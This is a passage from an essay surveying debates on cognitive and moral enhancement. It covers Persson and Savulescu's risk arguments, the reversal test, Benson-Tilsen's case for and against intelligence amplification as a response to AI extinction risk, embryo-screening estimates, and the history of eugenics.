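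Harris also points out that incompetent people could cause a catastrophe without meaning to, and that threats such as asteroids and new diseases don't come from bad motives. If we delayed cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready, people would meanwhile die of things that faster science could have prevented. Elizabeth Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that moral enhancement would require great scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement might bring about. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that Persson and Savulescu's proposal threatens the development of the moral enhancement they want.

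Persson and Savulescu reply that they never proposed waiting. They had said that scientific progress made things worse in one respect, not overall, and they ask why we can't pursue moral and cognitive enhancement at once. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* goes further than the 2008 paper. It reports their later speculation that technology has been bad overall ever since it gave people the means to end life on Earth, as long as people can't handle those means responsibly. But they accept that moral enhancement depends on further science. *The current debate* (2012) judges their defence against Fenton largely successful but says they left this objection of hers unanswered. Once they accept her premise, their argument supports funding moral enhancement but gives little reason to slow down cognitive enhancement.

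Their remaining disagreement with Fenton is about risk. She quotes their view that it would be "almost crazy" to enter a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. Fenton replies that the gains from science are not small for people who live with disease or crop failure. She also thinks that *not* enhancing people could be fatal if, for example, only smarter scientists could stop climate change in time. This seems a good reply, because anyone who gives special weight to slight risks of catastrophe has to do the same for the risks of not enhancing people.

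Harris's last objection is that moral enhancement would take away our freedom to do wrong, without which he thinks there is no virtue in doing right. Persson and Savulescu answer that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the best people do now, and we don't think of those people as robots. Their answer is convincing for someone who wants to be good and keeps failing, but less convincing for compulsory treatment, because a person who refuses it objects to others deciding what he will want.

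Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend an imaginary "God Machine" that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. Harris (2016), replying in *Moral Blindness*, notes that they now distinguish between improving morality and making people more motivated to be moral. The distinction matters because a strongly motivated person with mistaken ideas may do great harm. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found the debate extremely polarized, with no consensus on any relevant aspect.

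### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that many people oppose cognitive enhancement because they are biased towards whatever already exists. One of their examples of this bias is a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the group with the more reliable supply chose what they already had, and only 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58 per cent chose to keep their less reliable service and 6 per cent chose the better one.

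To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord ask people who think that raising intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Most will say no. They must then believe that the present level is better than anything a little above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they need to give a reason for believing it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, applies the test in *HIA and X-risk part 1* to the risk that advanced AI will wipe out humanity:

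1. Making many people less intelligent would not lower the risk.
2. It is implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the safest.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

He acknowledges that this isn't really a proof. Someone could reject the first step, since less intelligent people would presumably take longer to build a dangerous AI, or might never manage it. Harris objected that Persson and Savulescu's fear of risk would justify making people less intelligent. But anyone who accepted that conclusion would pass the reversal test.

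The second step also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If the present level isn't the safest, a small change in one direction would reduce the risk. But we still wouldn't know what a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points would do, because the risk could fall for the first ten points and then rise.

The reversal test compares settled levels of intelligence and ignores the disruption of moving between them. A country may be right not to rebuild every railway line, even if it knows a different gauge would have been better. In his second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen describes a disruption of this sort. Our laws and institutions, including whatever ability they have to control dangerous technology, have adapted to people as they are, and might not keep up with a fast change. He notes that this answers the reversal test by giving a reason to think the status quo is best.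 But it is an argument more against raising intelligence quickly than against raising it at all. At the average rate of the Flynn effect, a gain of 30 points would take about a century.

Even if the change eventually made humanity safer, the risk might rise first. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.2 per cent now, would be 1 per cent for thirty years while people adjusted, and would then drop to 0.05 per cent. Those thirty years would add roughly 24 percentage points of risk, and each later year would remove 0.15, so offsetting the increase would take about 160 years. Benson-Tilsen might think that worthwhile for a species that could last for millions of years, but the people alive during the transition would bear the added risk for a benefit that went to their distant descendants.

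Unequal access causes a different problem for the test. Someone who objects that only the rich would get smarter isn't claiming that today's average is ideal. She could consistently welcome a gain for everyone and oppose a gain for a few, so asking her about *lowering* everyone's intelligence wouldn't expose any bias. Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed a way of meeting its burden of proof.

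### The case for more brainpower

Persson and Savulescu fear greater intelligence because harm is easier than benefit, and Benson-Tilsen favours it for nearly the same reason. He argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, so extra brainpower will help people who want good outcomes more than it helps people who want bad ones. Cutting a patient in a way that helps takes much more knowledge than just cutting them open, and getting usable power from nuclear fuel is much harder than letting it melt down. This matters most for problems that allow only one attempt. People trying to build a safe superintelligence may not survive their first mistake, while people trying to build a dangerous AI can fail many times and learn from each failure.

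Whether his inference or Persson and Savulescu's is right depends on what people already know how to do. If terrorists already have the recipe for a deadly virus, new ideas will mostly help people who make vaccines, but if nobody has a recipe, new ideas may give them one. On Benson-Tilsen's own account, superhuman AI is the second kind of case, because nobody has built one yet and some of the research that would lead to it still lacks difficult ideas.

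His other main argument is that if only a few people could become smarter, they might escape society's control, but if everyone could, the majority would also get better at enforcing its rules. This is plausible for crimes that the majority can stop by outnumbering or outwitting the criminals, but much less so when one offender in ten million is enough to do the harm, as in Persson and Savulescu's examples.

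Benson-Tilsen adds that a society with many more geniuses would have less reason to gamble on AI, because people could cure diseases themselves. He also thinks AI researchers would see the danger more clearly if they were smarter, and might stop.

### Benson-Tilsen's case against his own proposal

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists ways amplification might make things worse. He imagines gains of 30 or 50 IQ points and assumes open access, partly because he thinks restricting it would be unethical and mostly unworkable. He also assumes that AI with human-like general intelligence would kill everyone unless researchers had first solved the alignment problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. His definition of intelligence includes judgement and creativity but not kindness, so he doesn't rely on smarter people being kinder.

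His first worry is that smarter people would speed up dangerous research. Some AI researchers develop existing ideas by spending enormous sums on computers. Others look for new ideas, which requires only ordinary computers and is therefore hard for governments to detect. He expects extra intelligence to help the search for new ideas more directly, while money and prestige would draw clever people into developing existing ones.

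Intelligence amplification might speed up regulation much less than research. Politicians need time to understand a danger and negotiate, and most of those now alive would get no smarter. If dangerous AI is 20 years away, a solution to the alignment problem 40 years away and an effective treaty 15 years away, the treaty arrives in time. But if amplification doubles the speed of all research and not of diplomacy, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 20, while the treaty still takes 15 and arrives too late.

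Alignment research might not get the same boost as other research. Benson-Tilsen thinks thousands of fairly clever people can help make AI more powerful, because they can try different things and quickly see what works. Alignment has fewer useful experiments and depends more on a few extremely able people who understand the whole problem.

He also worries that people's values would lag behind their abilities, because changing what people care about depends more on time and persuasion than on new ideas. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength and self-control might be safe, but one who gained only the strength would be a disaster. Amplified people might also be overconfident or have parents who were unusually willing to break rules, and ordinary people would find it harder to notice when amplified people were mistaken or lying.

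Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe everything on this list, though he says some of it gives him real pause. His general reply to such worries, in part 1, is that if society steers clever people into dangerous work, that is a hard problem we need more brainpower to solve. But the same reply could be made to any bad result, and if every harm from greater intelligence counts as a reason for still more intelligence, no evidence could ever count against amplification.

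One reader made a harder objection to answer, which was that producing more very intelligent people may not help much if they mostly don't notice the risks of AI, or notice them and do something else. The reader estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, assuming the usual bell curve holds for the whole world, yet almost none of them work on those risks. After another reader pointed out that this figure was too high, the first lowered it to between one and eight million, which hardly affects the point. Benson-Tilsen called the objection a good question and tentatively answered that amplification is still highly valuable, but that it is also important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting.

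### Augmenting the people who work on alignment

On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest the narrower step of making some researchers smart enough to solve the alignment problem, which they think is solvable but beyond anyone now alive. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when an experiment fails, but a failed experiment with superintelligence might kill everyone. Someone one or two steps smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when he was fooling himself, and expect an idea to work only when it would.

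They describe augmented people as "pre-aligned" because such people would still have human brains and emotions. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that some very intelligent people are very altruistic and that we have some chance of telling kind people from sociopathic ones. Even if augmented researchers failed at alignment, they might design better treaties and institutions.

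This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI that wants titanium cubes wouldn't become kinder as it got smarter. Their proposal requires only that people who already care about others keep caring as they become somewhat smarter. They want candidates who are visibly altruistic from the start because they don't expect extra intelligence to make anyone care.

But human motives also include the wish to dominate, and greater ability would help people act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They think the problem is manageable if the candidates start out altruistic, become smarter only slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

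The first of those conditions is hard to meet with the most promising technology. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen says that changing the genes of embryos is "the way that will work". An embryo has no record of altruism, so the planners would have to amplify people first and learn their characters twenty years later. By then, the candidates might be better at hiding their motives than the judges were at detecting them. Editing the genes of adults would let planners choose people they already knew, but Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit for the gain in intelligence is two or three standard deviations. Nobody can yet deliver the edits to enough brain cells or prevent them from damaging DNA.

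The reassurance about shared motives also applies only to modest gains in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people seven standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion is that intelligent, so probably nobody like that has ever lived. We therefore have no evidence about how such a person would behave. He considers copying brains into computers even riskier, because the brain structures that matter most for values are especially hard to model, and engineers might produce a mind with distorted values.

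Yudkowsky and Soares think the researchers would need years or decades, so governments would first have to stop the development of superintelligence. They don't offer augmentation as a way to win a race against AI companies.

### What embryo screening can deliver

Parents who use in vitro fertilization can already have their embryos' genes tested. A laboratory adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a score, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest. If the chosen embryo scores $s$ standard deviations above what its parents' embryos would average, and the score explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in IQ, the expected gain in IQ points is

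$$G=15\,s\,\sqrt{R^2}$$

For the best of five embryos, $s$ is only about 0.8, partly because embryos with the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. If the score explains 5 per cent of the variation, the gain is just under 3 points. Choosing from ten embryos instead of five raises the gain by only about a third.

These gains are averages, and the result for any one child would be very uncertain. Siblings differ by about 12 IQ points on average, so parents would often not get the more intelligent child.

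Benson-Tilsen cites a more accurate score that explains more than 12 per cent of the variation, which would give about 4 points with five embryos. That estimate is probably too high, because part of a score's accuracy usually comes from differences between families and doesn't help in choosing between siblings. A gain of 2 to 4 points seems a reasonable estimate for 2026, with a smaller gain for families of non-European descent, since most of the genetic data come from Europeans.

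Benson-Tilsen gets 50 points from the same formula by setting $s$ at 10. No couple could produce enough embryos for that, so laboratories would have to edit cells or put them through many rounds of selection. The calculation assumes that each variant would still add the same amount in a genome unlike that of anyone who has ever lived. He says the main bottleneck is practical. An embryo needs the right pattern of chemical marks on its DNA to develop normally, and scientists don't fully know how to produce that pattern in an altered cell. He thinks they could plausibly manage it within five or ten years, given perhaps 200 million to a billion dollars, though the children would then have to grow up. One of his readers guessed that useful amplification of intelligence was about fifty years away.

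### Disability, equality and eugenics

Some disabled people and their advocates object that choosing embryos for intelligence expresses the view that it would be better if people with intellectual disabilities didn't exist. Defenders reply that iodized salt also prevents intellectual disability, and nobody takes it as an insult. The comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because iodine helps a child who would have been born anyway, whereas screening replaces one possible child with another. Governments may also spend less on helping children with disabilities if fewer are born and people come to see those births as the parents' fault.

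One objection from critics who care about equality, which Bostrom and Ord quote from the bioethicist Søren Holm, is that a gain shared by everyone might benefit no one, because not everybody can go to Oxford. That holds for places at Oxford, but a vaccine is no less useful to one family because another family has it. Fenton, following Allen Buchanan, argues that cognitive enhancement can be worth more to each person when others have it too. In the cooperation experiments, less able students earned more in mixed groups.

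The other objection is that the gain wouldn't be shared. Benson-Tilsen guesses that one method of strong amplification would cost very roughly $100,000 per genome, and he expects equal access only after an expensive early stage. Children born in that stage would have a head start of perhaps decades, which they could use to get rich and influence the rules about who got access next.

Governments have acted on similar ideas before, through eugenics. In the twentieth century more than thirty American states passed sterilization laws, and doctors sterilized about 60,000 people. Officials had labelled many of them "feeble-minded", sometimes on the basis of intelligence tests. In 1927 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, after the state claimed that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all mentally deficient. The daughter later made her school's honour roll. Nazi Germany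 sterilized around 400,000 people and went on to murder large numbers of disabled people.

Supporters of amplification say that parents, not the state, would decide. That difference is important, but it may not last. Persson and Savulescu wanted moral enhancement to be compulsory, and Benson-Tilsen warns that some regimes might force people to use amplification. Parents could also face pressure without any law. If most children in a class had 30 extra IQ points, a couple who refused amplification would know that their child might struggle to keep up, and schools and employers might come to treat ordinary intelligence as a disability.
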